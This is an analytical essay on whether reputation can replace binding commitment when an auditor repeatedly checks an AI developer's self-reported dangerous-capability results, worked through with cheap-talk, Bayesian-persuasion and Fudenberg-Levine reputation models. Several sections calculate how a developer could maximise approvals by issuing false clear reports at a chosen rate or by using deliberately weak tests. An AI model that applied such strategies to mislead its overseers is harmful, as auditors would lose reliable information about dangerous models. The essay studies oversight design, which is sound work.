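# Can reputation replace binding commitment when an auditor repeatedly checks an AI developer's reported test results?

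## The reporting problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results themselves, usually in a system card. This is a technical report on how the company developed, evaluated and deployed the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without evaluating the models. Most readers of a system card similarly have the document but not the tests behind it, and they have to decide how far to rely on it before anyone can check it.

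Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical case. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses when it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It ran most of the card's evaluations itself, with help from some outside testers.

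Outsiders judge such claims one at a time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card in the series, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the CB-2 finding but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. He rejected the company's judgement on a separate threshold for AI autonomy. Firmer checks come later, if at all. The evaluation group METR had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and covered models from July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

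The *developer* is the company that reports its model's test results. The *auditor* decides how far to rely on each report and may later check it. A *clear report* is a report that the model is below a danger threshold. A *false clear* is a clear report about a model that is above the threshold, and an *admission* is a truthful report that the model is above it. The *check* is whatever the auditor learns afterwards about whether the report was true. The developer wants the auditor to believe its clear reports, but it cannot bind itself to report honestly. The question is whether its wish to be believed next time can replace a binding commitment.

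### One report, no promises

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a game that fits this situation closely, although its own example is a health agency issuing warnings about an infectious disease. In the AI version, a new model is clear with probability 0.4 and dangerous with probability 0.6, and the developer and the auditor both know these odds. (The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates about real models.) Only the developer sees the test result, and it reports the model as either clear or dangerous. The auditor then approves or rejects the model. The auditor scores 1 for approving a clear model or rejecting a dangerous one and 0 for a mistake, so it approves only if it thinks the model is at least as likely to be clear as dangerous. The developer scores 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, whether the model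 is clear or dangerous.

Without binding promises, this is a game of *cheap talk*, in which sending a message does not directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver cannot verify the message before acting. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model is the classic treatment. Analysing such a game means looking for an *equilibrium*, a plan for each player such that neither could do better by changing only its own plan, with the auditor drawing correct inferences from the developer's plan.

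If clear reports won approval more often than reports of danger, the developer would file a clear report whatever it had found. The report would then carry no information, and the auditor's estimate would stay at 0.4, which is too low for approval. More generally, every message the developer uses must have the same chance of approval, since otherwise the developer would switch to a message with a better chance. The auditor's estimates after the various messages must also average out to 0.4, so at least one message leaves the estimate below one half and is certain to be rejected. Because the messages all have the same chance of approval, they are all rejected. In every equilibrium, the auditor ignores the reports and approves nothing.

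Both sides lose from this. The developer gets no approvals, even for the 40% of its models that are safe. The auditor is right 60% of the time, but only because 60% of the models are dangerous. It could have been right every time if it had been able to trust the developer's reports.

### Two binding promises

A *binding commitment* is a reporting rule that the developer fixes in advance and cannot depart from after seeing the result. The obvious candidate is to report honestly. The auditor then believes every report, approves the 40% of models that are clear, and never makes a mistake.

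The developer can do better for itself. Let it commit to admitting only some of its bad results and to issuing a false clear in a share q of them. Out of 100 models, 40 are clear and yield true clear reports, while 60q of the dangerous ones yield false clears. The auditor knows the rule, and it approves on a clear report as long as the true ones make up at least half of the total:

40 / (40 + 60q) ≥ 1/2, which means q ≤ 2/3.

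At q = 2/3 there are 80 clear reports, half of them false, and the auditor approves all 80. As Mathevet and colleagues set out, for any starting probability μ below one half, the developer's best rule has a false-clear rate of μ/(1−μ) and wins approval with probability 2μ. No rule can do better here because the auditor approves only when its estimate is at least 0.5, and its estimates must average 0.4, so it can approve at most 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the time.

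This is the central result of a literature that began with *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions from a judge. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions. She isn't fooled, because a defendant whom the investigation incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

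The prosecutor never lies, either. He chooses what to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. An AI developer could likewise reach its 80% without lying, by choosing a test so insensitive that two thirds of dangerous models pass it and then truthfully reporting every pass. In the game, a weak test is equivalent to misreported results, because an auditor who knows how often dangerous models pass the test is as well informed as one who knows the false-clear rate.

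At a false-clear rate of exactly two thirds, the auditor is indifferent between approving and rejecting. The 80% figure assumes that the auditor then approves, following Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. This assumption has little effect on the result. If the developer issued false clears in 65% of bad cases, the auditor would slightly prefer to approve, and the developer would still win approval 79% of the time.

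| Reporting rule | Dangerous models that get a false clear | Models approved | Auditor's decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Reports carry no information | 0% | 60% |
| Binding honesty | None | 40% | 100% |
| Developer's best binding rule | Two thirds | 80% | 60% |

### Whose commitment?

Under the developer's best rule, the auditor is right about the 40 clear models it approves and the 20 dangerous ones the developer admits to. That is 60 out of 100, the same score it would get by ignoring every report. This equality doesn't depend on the choice of 0.4. The developer raises its false-clear rate until the auditor is only just willing to approve, and at that point the auditor gains nothing by approving. Similarly, the prosecutor's judge is right 70% of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everyone.

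An auditor that ignores reports turns away 40 safe models, while one facing the developer's best rule approves 40 dangerous ones. The scoring treats these errors as equally bad, which hardly anyone would accept for weapons-related thresholds. If a more cautious auditor required 90% confidence that a model was safe before approving it, the developer's best rule would produce false clears for only about 7% of dangerous models and win approval for about 44% of all models, compared with 40% under honesty. Caution therefore greatly narrows the gap between the developer's best rule and honesty. The auditor still gains nothing from the reports, because by its own weighting of the two errors it does no better than if it had rejected every model.

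Reputation could therefore fully replace the commitment the developer would like, giving the developer its full 80%, without replacing a commitment to honesty. The auditor could then be no better off than with no reports.

The first is also much easier. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender whose official report is binding only with some probability. In its central bank example, a political leader dictates the message the rest of the time, and the firm reading it cannot tell which has happened. In a similar version of the reporting game, a developer's testing team follows a binding rule half the time, and management files a clear report regardless of the results the other half. If the team's rule is honesty, half of the dangerous models get a false clear. The auditor approves 70 models in 100 and makes the right decision on 70. But a developer free to choose the team's rule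 would have it issue false clears in one third of bad cases. This brings the overall false-clear rate back up to two thirds, approvals back to 80 and the auditor's correct decisions back down to 60. The developer can get the same result, by adjusting the rule, whenever it binds at least a third of the time. A weak commitment can therefore give the developer everything a full one would, whereas if the team's rule is honesty, any weakness in the commitment makes the auditor less accurate.

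### Getting a promise out of repetition

Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples of binding commitment. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals refuse clinical trials that were not registered in advance. They also mention organisations that commit "informally through reputation", and they show that no sender, however strong or weak its power to commit, can gain more from communication than the commitment payoff (what the sender earns under its best binding rule, here 0.8). For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a legal duty is a transparency mandate, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* lists such mandates among the cases its simulation could model, to see whether a provider would over-promise, under-promise or credibly commit, but does not work through that case.

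Without a mandate, a developer that cares only about the current round will break either promise when it gets a bad result, because a clear report would win approval and an admission would not.

Suppose instead that the developer reports to the auditor repeatedly, with a check after every round, and that the auditor believes the developer until the first false clear and never afterwards. A false clear gains the developer one approval in the current round but loses it an average of 0.4 approvals in each later round. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on the developer's *patience*, δ, which is the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. The future loss is 0.4 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 0.4δ/(1−δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/1.4, about 0.71. Mathevet and colleagues assume at least this much patience throughout.

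Repetition thus makes honesty possible, but it also allows other outcomes. With the same payoffs and the same patience, there is another equilibrium in which the auditor never believes the developer's reports and the developer never gives it reason to, and there are many more in between. Game theorists usually narrow the set of equilibria by making the auditor slightly unsure what kind of developer it faces. A *type* is a hidden, lasting trait of the developer that determines how it reports. A *commitment type* follows one reporting rule whatever the incentives, and the *honest type* is the commitment type that always reports truthfully. A *strategic developer* reports whatever serves its long-run interest, which may include imitating a commitment type. The developer's *reputation* is the probability the auditor assigns to its being a particular commitment type. The auditor makes the best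 decision it can in each round, without planning for later rounds, and then updates its beliefs about the developer's type.

The auditor updates its belief about the developer using Bayes' rule. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% belief that the developer is the honest type and thinks that a strategic developer would issue false clears for half of its dangerous models. A clear report that proves correct leaves the developer's reputation unchanged, because both types would have sent it. A single false clear reduces the reputation to zero permanently. Only a correct admission that a model is dangerous raises it, in this case to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

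Suppose the commitment type instead issues false clears in two thirds of bad cases, and the other numbers stay the same. A false clear now raises the developer's reputation from 10% to about 13%, because this type issues them more often than the strategic developer does. An admission lowers it to about 7%. Reputation here means the belief that someone follows a given rule, which need not be a good one. Mathevet and colleagues ask whether reputation can replace legal commitment and, using a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, answer that it nearly can for a very patient sender. They mean the commitment the sender would most like to make, which in the reporting game is to admit to one dangerous model in three.

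## What Fudenberg and Levine prove about a patient developer

The theorem behind that answer grew out of a puzzle about chain stores. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a monopolist with a shop in each of many towns, facing one possible rival in each town in turn. Fighting a rival is less profitable for the monopolist than sharing the market. Selten showed that if everyone knows the monopolist's interests, fighting early rivals won't frighten off later ones, even though it seems as if it should. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist will share the market, and the last rival enters. A fight in the town before last therefore deters nobody, so the rival there enters too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

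Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by making the rivals slightly unsure whether the monopolist dislikes fighting. In their numerical example, the rivals see a one in ten chance that the monopolist benefits from fighting, and each rival would gain as much from a shared market as it would lose in a fight. A monopolist that dislikes fighting is then willing to fight, because giving way once would reveal its interests and bring in every later rival. The rivals stay out until only three towns remain, whether the game starts with ten towns or a thousand.

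In Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, the rivals instead allow for a small chance that the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting, even when fighting is unprofitable. Such a firm is an early version of the commitment type. Without some doubt of this kind, a rival that has watched the firm fight a hundred times has no reason to expect it to fight again.

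Both models depend on which odd type the rivals have in mind. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that a small chance that the monopolist always gives way would have changed nothing. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin had also shown in 1986 that a theorist who is free to choose the odd type can make a wide range of outcomes equilibria. Fudenberg and Levine got around this by asking only how badly the long-lived player could do, rather than trying to work out how everyone behaves.

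### The two theorems

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and has seen everything that happened before. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the type that always takes the action to which the long-lived player would most like to commit. Then in every equilibrium the player's payoff is above a certain floor, and the floor approaches the commitment payoff as the player's patience δ approaches 1. (Payoffs here are averages per round, weighted by δ.)

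The 1989 theorem covers commitments without randomising. In the reporting game, honesty is the best of these for the developer. If the auditor thinks there is any chance that the developer is the honest type, a patient enough developer should therefore earn at least close to the honest payoff of 0.4 per round. The developer's best rule overall is a false-clear rate of two thirds, which earns 0.8, but an auditor can't observe a rate from any single report.

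Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the result to opponents who see only a noisy sign of the player's actions. This covers rules that randomise, since each report is a noisy sign of the probabilities behind it. The paper also puts a ceiling on the player's payoff. If different rules produce visibly different patterns of outcomes over time, and the opponents give some weight to a rich enough set of commitment types, the floor and the ceiling both approach the most the player could earn by committing to any rule, randomised or not. In the reporting game, that limit is 0.8.

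Both theorems hold even if the opponents think the commitment type is unlikely, as long as they don't rule it out. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives the example of customers who suspect only that a firm might be the type that never makes an effort. That suspicion leaves the set of equilibria much as it was. Similarly, the developer's payoff would not improve if the auditor suspected only that the developer might be a type that always lies.

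### How many audits before trust

A strategic developer can always report exactly as the honest type would, forever. In equilibrium, it must earn at least as much as this imitation would bring, or it would switch. We can therefore find a lower bound on its payoff by working out how long an auditor could keep distrusting a developer that never files a false clear.

In the same reporting game, 40% of models are clear and 60% are dangerous, and the auditor starts with a 1% belief that the developer is the honest type. The auditor checks every report, including those it rejected, and the check always reveals the truth. We also assume that every type reports a clear model as clear, so only dangerous models test the developer's honesty.

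The auditor rejects clear reports only when it expects false clears for at least two thirds of dangerous models, and so admissions for at most one third. Suppose the auditor is rejecting clear reports, the model is dangerous, and the developer admits it. By Bayes' rule, the developer's new reputation is its old one divided by the probability the auditor had assigned to an admission. That probability was at most one third, so the reputation at least triples. The odds of honesty, meaning the probability that the developer is the honest type divided by the probability that it isn't, rise by at least the same factor.

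Starting from 1%, the reputation rises to at least 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81% with successive admissions. Once it is above one third, the auditor can no longer distrust clear reports, because the honest type alone makes an admission likely enough. So the developer can make at most four admissions while the auditor still distrusts clear reports. Since six models in ten are dangerous, four admissions take about seven audited reports on average.

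True clear reports, as before, don't change the developer's reputation, because a long run of safe models shows nothing about what the developer would do with a dangerous one. Fudenberg and Levine point out that in games where the players don't move simultaneously, two different strategies can look the same from outside.

Four admissions is a worst case, which arises only if the auditor expects a strategic developer to make admissions just often enough that each one provides as little evidence as possible, but not so often that the auditor starts to trust clear reports. If the auditor expects a strategic developer to always file a clear report, one admission raises the reputation from 1% to 100%. Mailath uses a similar argument to show that a firm imitating the commitment type has at most one bad round in equilibria where nobody randomises and there is one commitment type.

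The same point rules out the equilibrium in which the auditor ignores every report and approves nothing. In the version where a strategic developer always files clear reports, it would lose nothing by making an admission, because the auditor was going to reject the model anyway. The auditor would then be certain that the developer was the honest type and would approve the next clear report. The developer would therefore gain by departing from its plan, so the plan can't be part of an equilibrium. Any equilibrium that gives a patient developer close to nothing fails for the same reason, though the developer may have to make several admissions to gain from departing.

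The auditor never has to conclude that the developer *is* the honest type. It may come to expect that a strategic developer will also admit most dangerous models, in which case the auditor learns little from an admission and the developer's reputation hardly changes. But then the auditor already trusts clear reports. Wolitzky explains that repeating an action convinces opponents only that the player will take it again, which is enough to secure the payoff.

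### What the delay costs

*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a short proof of the general bound. If the player always takes the commitment type's action, the number of rounds in which opponents gave that action a probability of π or less is at most ln μ / ln π, where μ is the prior probability of that type. Only rounds with dangerous models count here. For a 1% prior and a threshold of one third, the bound is 4.2, which gives the four admissions. For a prior a hundred times smaller, 0.01%, the bound only doubles to 8.4, so at most eight admissions can pass, which take about 13 audited reports on average.

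A more patient developer loses a smaller share of its payoff while waiting to be believed. In the worst case, all the distrust comes at the start, when rounds count most, and the developer earns nothing until the fourth admission and 0.4 per round afterwards. Waiting for one admission multiplies the value of everything that follows by 0.6δ/(1 − 0.4δ). At δ = 0.9 this factor is 0.84, and four such waits leave 51% of the long-run payoff, so the developer could lose up to about half of what it would have earned if the auditor had believed it from the start. At δ = 0.99 it loses under 7%.

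With the 0.01% prior, the loss could be as high as 74% at δ = 0.9 but at most about 12.5% at δ = 0.99. A developer that puts 90% weight on the next round therefore has quite a weak guarantee, even though 0.9 is well above the 0.71 that made honesty possible in the previous section's simple repeated game. That game had an equilibrium in which the auditor believed the developer from the outset, whereas the guarantee here has to cover every equilibrium, including the one in which the auditor is most suspicious.

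All this assumes enough rounds. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which the players' actions can end the relationship early. It notes that play may then stop well before the opponents have used up the rounds in which they can remain distrustful, in which case the long-lived player never gets to build its reputation. An average of seven audits therefore doesn't help a developer if the auditor leaves after three.

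### Gossner's proof

The count of admissions works because the honest type never files a false clear and the check never errs, so a developer that imitates the type can only gain reputation. If checks are noisy, or if the type lies at some rate, the developer can imitate the type perfectly and still lose reputation after an unlucky round. The 1992 proof handled this with fairly heavy probability theory. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter proof using relative entropy, a measure from information theory. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, set it out step by step.

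It begins with what they call a "grain of truth" in the auditor's beliefs. Let ε be the auditor's starting belief in the commitment type. Let p be the true probability of each possible record of reports and checks if the developer imitates that type, and let q be the probability the auditor gives to the same record beforehand. The auditor puts weight ε on facing exactly this type, so

q = εp + (1 − ε)p′,

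where p′ is what the auditor expects from all the other types together, the strategic one included. It follows that q is always at least ε times p. With a 1% prior, nothing that happens can be more than 100 times as likely as the auditor thought it was.

Relative entropy turns this into a measure of how badly the auditor predicts:

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The sum runs over everything the auditor might see, and the logarithm is natural. The measure is zero when the auditor's probabilities are right and grows as they get worse. Suppose the auditor expects admissions for a third of dangerous models and the developer admits them all. The error is log 3, or about 1.1, for a dangerous model and zero for a clear one, so the average error per round is 0.6 × 1.1, or about 0.66.

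Because p/q is at most 1/ε, the relative entropy of the whole record is at most −log ε, which is 4.6 for a prior of 1% and 9.2 for a prior of 0.01%. The proof relies on this limit holding for a record of any length.

Relative entropy also obeys a chain rule, so the error in predicting a whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in predicting each round, given the rounds before it. The auditor's errors over all future rounds therefore add up to no more than −log ε on average. This means the auditor may be slightly wrong for many rounds, but on average it will be badly wrong in only a few.

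In the reporting game, an auditor that distrusts an honestly reporting developer makes an error of at least 0.66 per round. A total error of 4.6 therefore allows for about seven such rounds, which agrees with the count of admissions. The method also makes it easy to drop the assumption that every type reports clear models as clear. If some developers might report a clear model as dangerous, an auditor can distrust the developer with an error of only 0.51, and the bound on the average number of distrustful rounds rises to nine.

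It remains to convert errors into payoffs. For each size of error, take the worst payoff that the developer could receive from an auditor whose prediction is off by no more than that. With the original assumption back in place, this worst payoff is 0.4 for errors below 0.66 and zero from there on. The errors vary from round to round, so the proof replaces this sudden drop with the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above it. Here the curve is a straight line from 0.4 at zero error down to zero at 0.66. No round has a weight of more than 1 − δ in the developer's average payoff, so the weighted average of the auditor's errors is at most (1 − δ) × (−log ε). By a standard property of convex curves (Jensen's inequality), the developer's payoff is at least the height of the curve at that point:

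payoff ≥ 0.4 × [1 − (1 − δ)(−log ε)/0.66].

A strategic developer can always imitate the type, so it earns at least this much in every equilibrium. At δ = 0.99 and a 1% prior, the formula guarantees 93% of the honest payoff, almost the same as the guarantee from counting admissions directly. At δ = 0.9 it guarantees only 30%, compared with 51% from the direct count. The general formula gives a weaker guarantee than the direct count for impatient developers, but it still works when no direct count is possible.

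A more patient developer can get the same guarantee from a smaller prior. For any fixed δ, a small enough prior makes the guarantee worthless, as Wolitzky notes. But the guarantee depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so the prior has to be extraordinarily small for this to happen. At δ = 0.99, a developer still keeps about half of the honest payoff if the auditor gives the honest type a chance of one in a hundred trillion.

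Nothing else about the auditor's beliefs appears in the formula. The auditor might think it far more likely that the developer will report honestly until its most important release and then lie than that it will always report honestly. Mailath's firm is similarly suspected of planning to make an effort until some date and then stop. The guarantee still holds because the auditor makes a prediction error each time it expects the lie and gets an admission, and the number of such errors it can make is limited.

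The proof doesn't need the players to have settled on an equilibrium either. According to Wolitzky, it only needs the opponents to respond sensibly to some strategy that a rational long-lived player might follow, and the long-lived player to respond sensibly in turn. The proof does need the auditor to be short-sighted, as assumed so far. A long-lived auditor might withhold its trust for fear of what the developer would do once trusted.

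### The price of noise

Mailath and Samuelson use a simple game between a firm and its customers to show how noise weakens the guarantee. In this *product-choice game*, the firm chooses high or low effort, and each customer buys a customised or a standard product without knowing the firm's choice. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
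|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm always earns more from low effort, so the customer buys the standard product and the firm earns 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, the customer would buy the customised product and the firm would earn 2. A customer is willing to buy the customised product if high effort is at least as likely as low.

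Suppose customers see past effort exactly and the firm always exerts high effort. A customer who still buys the standard product must have thought the probability of high effort was at most one half, so their prediction error is at least log 2, about 0.69. With a 1% prior on the high-effort type, fewer than seven customers can buy the standard product.

Now suppose customers see only whether past products turned out well, which happens two thirds of the time after high effort and one third after low. A customer who thinks the two efforts equally likely expects a good product half the time, when the true figure under high effort is two thirds. The critical prediction error therefore falls from 0.69 to about 0.06. With the same 1% prior, customers can distrust the firm for up to about 81 rounds on average. To guarantee the firm 90% of its commitment payoff, δ has to be about 0.985 when customers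 see effort and about 0.999 when they see only the product.

With these odds and no commitment type, the noisy game has only one equilibrium outcome, low effort in every round, no matter how patient the firm is. Ordinary threats to stop buying after a bad product don't work, because bad products are so common even when the firm is trying. If there is a small chance that the firm is the high-effort type, a patient enough firm is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that noise lowers this guarantee but widens the gap between it and what the firm could get if there were no doubt about its type.

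For an AI developer, noise would mean that a check sometimes passes a dangerous model or fails a safe one. The theorem still holds as long as honest and dishonest reporting lead to different frequencies of check results, but the auditor needs more audits to trust the developer. The theorem can fail if the auditor learns nothing about the reports it rejects.

### Imitating a type that lies

A developer that wants more than the honest payoff has to imitate a type that issues some false clears. Even if the auditor's checks are perfect, each one reveals only a single report, so the auditor has to infer the rate of false clears. The same effect appears in Mailath and Samuelson's game. If the firm imitates a type that exerts high effort two thirds of the time, the critical error is only about 0.06, even when customers see the firm's effort every time.

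The same method gives the figures for the reporting game. In each row of the table, the assumptions are a 1% prior on one type, perfect checks, and no type that reports clear models as dangerous. The last two columns come from Gossner's formula.

| False-clear rate of the type | Models approved once the auditor trusts clear reports | Distrustful rounds, average at most | Approvals guaranteed at δ = 0.99 | Approvals guaranteed at δ = 0.999 |
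|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 40% | 7 | 37% | 40% |
| One third | 60% | 33 | 40% | 58% |
| One half | 70% | 130 | None | 61% |
| 65% | 79% | About 12,400 | None | None |

The more profitable the type, the longer the auditor can take to trust it. A rate of 65% is so close to the two thirds at which the auditor stops approving that it takes thousands of reports to tell them apart. Guaranteeing the developer even half of the 79% requires a δ of about 0.99996. If the auditor gives some weight to several of these types, the developer gets the highest of their guarantees. At δ = 0.99, that is roughly what it would earn by binding itself to honesty, which is far below 80%.

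The theorem therefore shows that reputation can replace a binding commitment to the developer's favourite promise, but it shows this only for a developer with almost unlimited patience. Its guarantee for the honest promise is good after a handful of audits. These figures are lower bounds, so a less patient developer may well earn more in a particular equilibrium.

### Payoffs without conduct

The honest row of the table doesn't show that developers will report honestly. Wolitzky warns that the long-lived player earns at least what constant imitation would bring, but needn't imitate the type in every round, or in any particular one. A strategic developer might file false clears whenever the gain outweighs the damage to its reputation. Mathevet and colleagues claim only that reputation can replace commitment "in value terms", and they describe the behaviour behind those values as largely unexplored.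 *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) examines, as a separate question, how often a patient player takes the commitment action.

The developer's payoff doesn't determine how well the auditor does, either. Suppose the developer wins approval for 40 models in 100, which is compatible with a guarantee of 0.4. Those may be the 40 clear models, in which case the auditor is right every time. But the developer might instead issue false clчear reports for two thirds of its 60 dangerous models, which would leave the auditor indifferent between approving and rejecting a clear report. If the auditor then approves half of the 80 clear reports at random, the developer again gets 40 approvals, but 20 are for dangerous models and the auditor is right only 60% of the time.

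A patient developer therefore benefits if the auditor thinks it might be an honest type, because this rules out the equilibria in which the auditor ignores reports and approves nothing. But it doesn't ensure that the reports are honest. If the auditor also gives some weight to types that lie at close to the best rate for the developer, an extremely patient developer is guaranteed nearly its full 0.8. The auditor then gains almost nothing from the reports, as with a binding promise.

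## How far an auditor discounts reports in equilibrium

A guarantee about the developer's payoff does not determine how the auditor responds to each report. The auditor can discount a clear report in two ways. It can only partly believe the report, for instance by giving it a 62% chance of being true. Or it can act on clear reports only some of the time, for instance by approving three in four models with clear reports.

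An auditor that is only partly convinced may still approve every time. In the reporting game, the auditor approves whenever its belief is above one half, so it approves every time at 62%, just as it would at 100%. It could reasonably approve some of the time and reject the rest only if its belief were exactly one half.

Repetition alone doesn't have to produce partial belief or partial approval. In the equilibrium where a patient developer stays honest for fear of losing the auditor's trust, the auditor fully believes every clear report and always approves. Either kind of discounting requires something that makes the developer lie at an intermediate rate.

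### One report and one check

Mathevet and colleagues get such a rate by adding a hidden commitment type, which reports every clear model and a fixed share of dangerous ones as clear. This share must be lower than under the developer's best binding rule (two thirds in the reporting game), so that an auditor certain of facing this type would approve on a clear report. After each round, the auditor learns whether the model was really clear. In a strategic developer's best equilibria, the developer also reports every clear model as clear, because calling one dangerous would prove that it isn't the commitment type.

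Let μ be the chance that a model is clear and r the developer's reputation. Let b be the share of dangerous models for which the commitment type files a false clear, and s the share for which a strategic developer does. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's belief that a model is clear, once it has seen a clear report, is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)[rb + (1 − r)s]).

The square bracket is the auditor's overall estimate of how often a dangerous model gets a false clear.

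Suppose μ is 0.4, the reputation is 0.3, the commitment type falsely clears 20% of dangerous models and a strategic developer falsely clears half. The auditor then expects the developer to falsely clear 41% of dangerous models (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5). After a clear report, the auditor believes the model is safe with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.41), or about 0.62, so it approves.

The check then changes the developer's reputation to

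- r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − r)(1 − s)] after an admission, and
- rb / [rb + (1 − r)s] after a false clear.

| What the check reveals | Chance the auditor gave it beforehand | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A true clear report | 40% | 30% |
| An admission | 35% | 41% |
| A false clear | 25% | 15% |

The three reputations in the last column, weighted by their chances, must average 30%, because an auditor that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it. But if the developer is strategic, the chance of a false clear is 30% rather than 25%, so the developer's reputation tends to fall.

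The auditor's partial belief is therefore a result of the model. The 0.62 follows from Bayes' rule, without assuming that auditors are sceptical by temperament. But two of the inputs are assumptions, namely the starting reputation and the commitment type's 20% rate. That rate matters even for a developer with a perfect reputation, because an auditor certain of facing the commitment type would still put only a 77% probability on a clear report being true. This remaining doubt comes entirely from how the modeller defined the type.

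The same belief could lead to partial approval if auditors had different standards. If a hundred auditors each required a different level of confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 62 of them would approve based on this report, though none would be choosing at random. An outsider who saw only the total could easily conclude, wrongly, that each auditor follows reports only some of the time.

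### What keeps a strategic developer partly honest

The 50% rate was only an illustration. In equilibrium, the strategic developer's rate must be in its own interest, and Mathevet and colleagues calculate that rate for each level of reputation.

A strategic developer with a dangerous model can win an approval now with a false clear, or give up the approval and improve its reputation with an admission. It will mix the two only if they are worth the same to it, so its average payoff from the next round on must be higher after an admission than after a false clear by (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.95, the gap is about 0.05 approvals per round.

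At middling reputations, the developer's lying rate produces this gap. The more often the auditor expects a strategic developer to lie, the more an admission raises the developer's reputation and the more a false clear lowers it. The rate can therefore settle at the level where the difference in reputation is worth one approval. The auditor strictly prefers to approve on a clear report, and after either kind of report the two sides play the equilibrium that is best for the developer at its new reputation. Mathevet and colleagues call this the region of efficient incentives, because keeping the developer partly honest doesn't require anyone to give up value.

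At low reputations, this doesn't work. There is a ceiling on the lying rate, beyond which the auditor would stop approving:

s ≤ (μ/(1 − μ) − rb)/(1 − r).

With the numbers above, the ceiling on the lying rate is 67% for a developer with almost no reputation, 72% at a reputation of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. Above about 0.42, the auditor would approve even if it expected a strategic developer to lie every time. In the region of costly incentives, a strategic developer lies at the ceiling rate, and even then its reputation changes too little to make an admission worthwhile. The auditor's belief after a clear report stays at one half throughout this region. A better reputation doesn't make the report more believable, because a strategic developer lies more often when its reputation is better.

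Something else then has to discourage false clears. The first option is to punish a false clear after a check reveals it, by moving to an equilibrium that is worse for the developer than its new reputation requires. If even the worst available equilibrium isn't bad enough to deter false clears, the auditor also has to reject some clear reports at random, which makes a false clear less attractive. This second kind of discounting is a last resort in this model. Mathevet and colleagues call it "poorly targeted" because the auditor rejects true clear reports along with false ones.

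At very high reputations, a strategic developer files a clear report every time. The auditor knows this, so a single admission would convince the auditor that the developer is the commitment type, and it would approve every later clear report. The developer still prefers the approval now. In the reporting game with δ = 0.95, it reaches such reputations only when its expected payoff is already about 0.95 approvals per round, so an admission could gain it little more. One false clear also does little damage, lowering a reputation of 99% only to 95%. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal cases of firms that relaxed their standards at the height of their popularity.

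### When random disregard disappears

Mathevet and colleagues computed the equilibria to find how often the auditor has to reject clear reports at random, which algebra alone doesn't settle. They varied the chance of a clear model from 0.1 to 0.45, δ from 0.9 to 0.999, and the commitment type's lying rate from 2% up to just below that of the best binding rule. The developer's best payoff rose with its reputation in every case. Random rejection was rare, and it disappeared when δ was 0.91 or more. At those values, the auditor follows every clear report in the developer's best equilibria, even when it thinks the report is as likely to be false as true.

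This result covers only the equilibria that are best for the developer, and play doesn't always stay in one of them. After a false clear at a low reputation, the developer's prospects have to be worse than the best available. One way to arrange this is a public coin toss that sends the players to either the best equilibrium or the worst. In the worst equilibria, the auditor ignores clear reports at some reputations. A patient developer may therefore still be ignored for a time, but this follows a false clear that a check has exposed. While play stays in the best equilibrium, the auditor approves every clear report.

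The model therefore doesn't support treating an auditor that approves three in four clear reports as the normal result of dealing with a patient developer of uncertain type. A modeler who wants such an auditor has to build in that behavior, for instance by giving the auditor a standard that varies from case to case or by letting it make mistakes.

### What a very patient developer does

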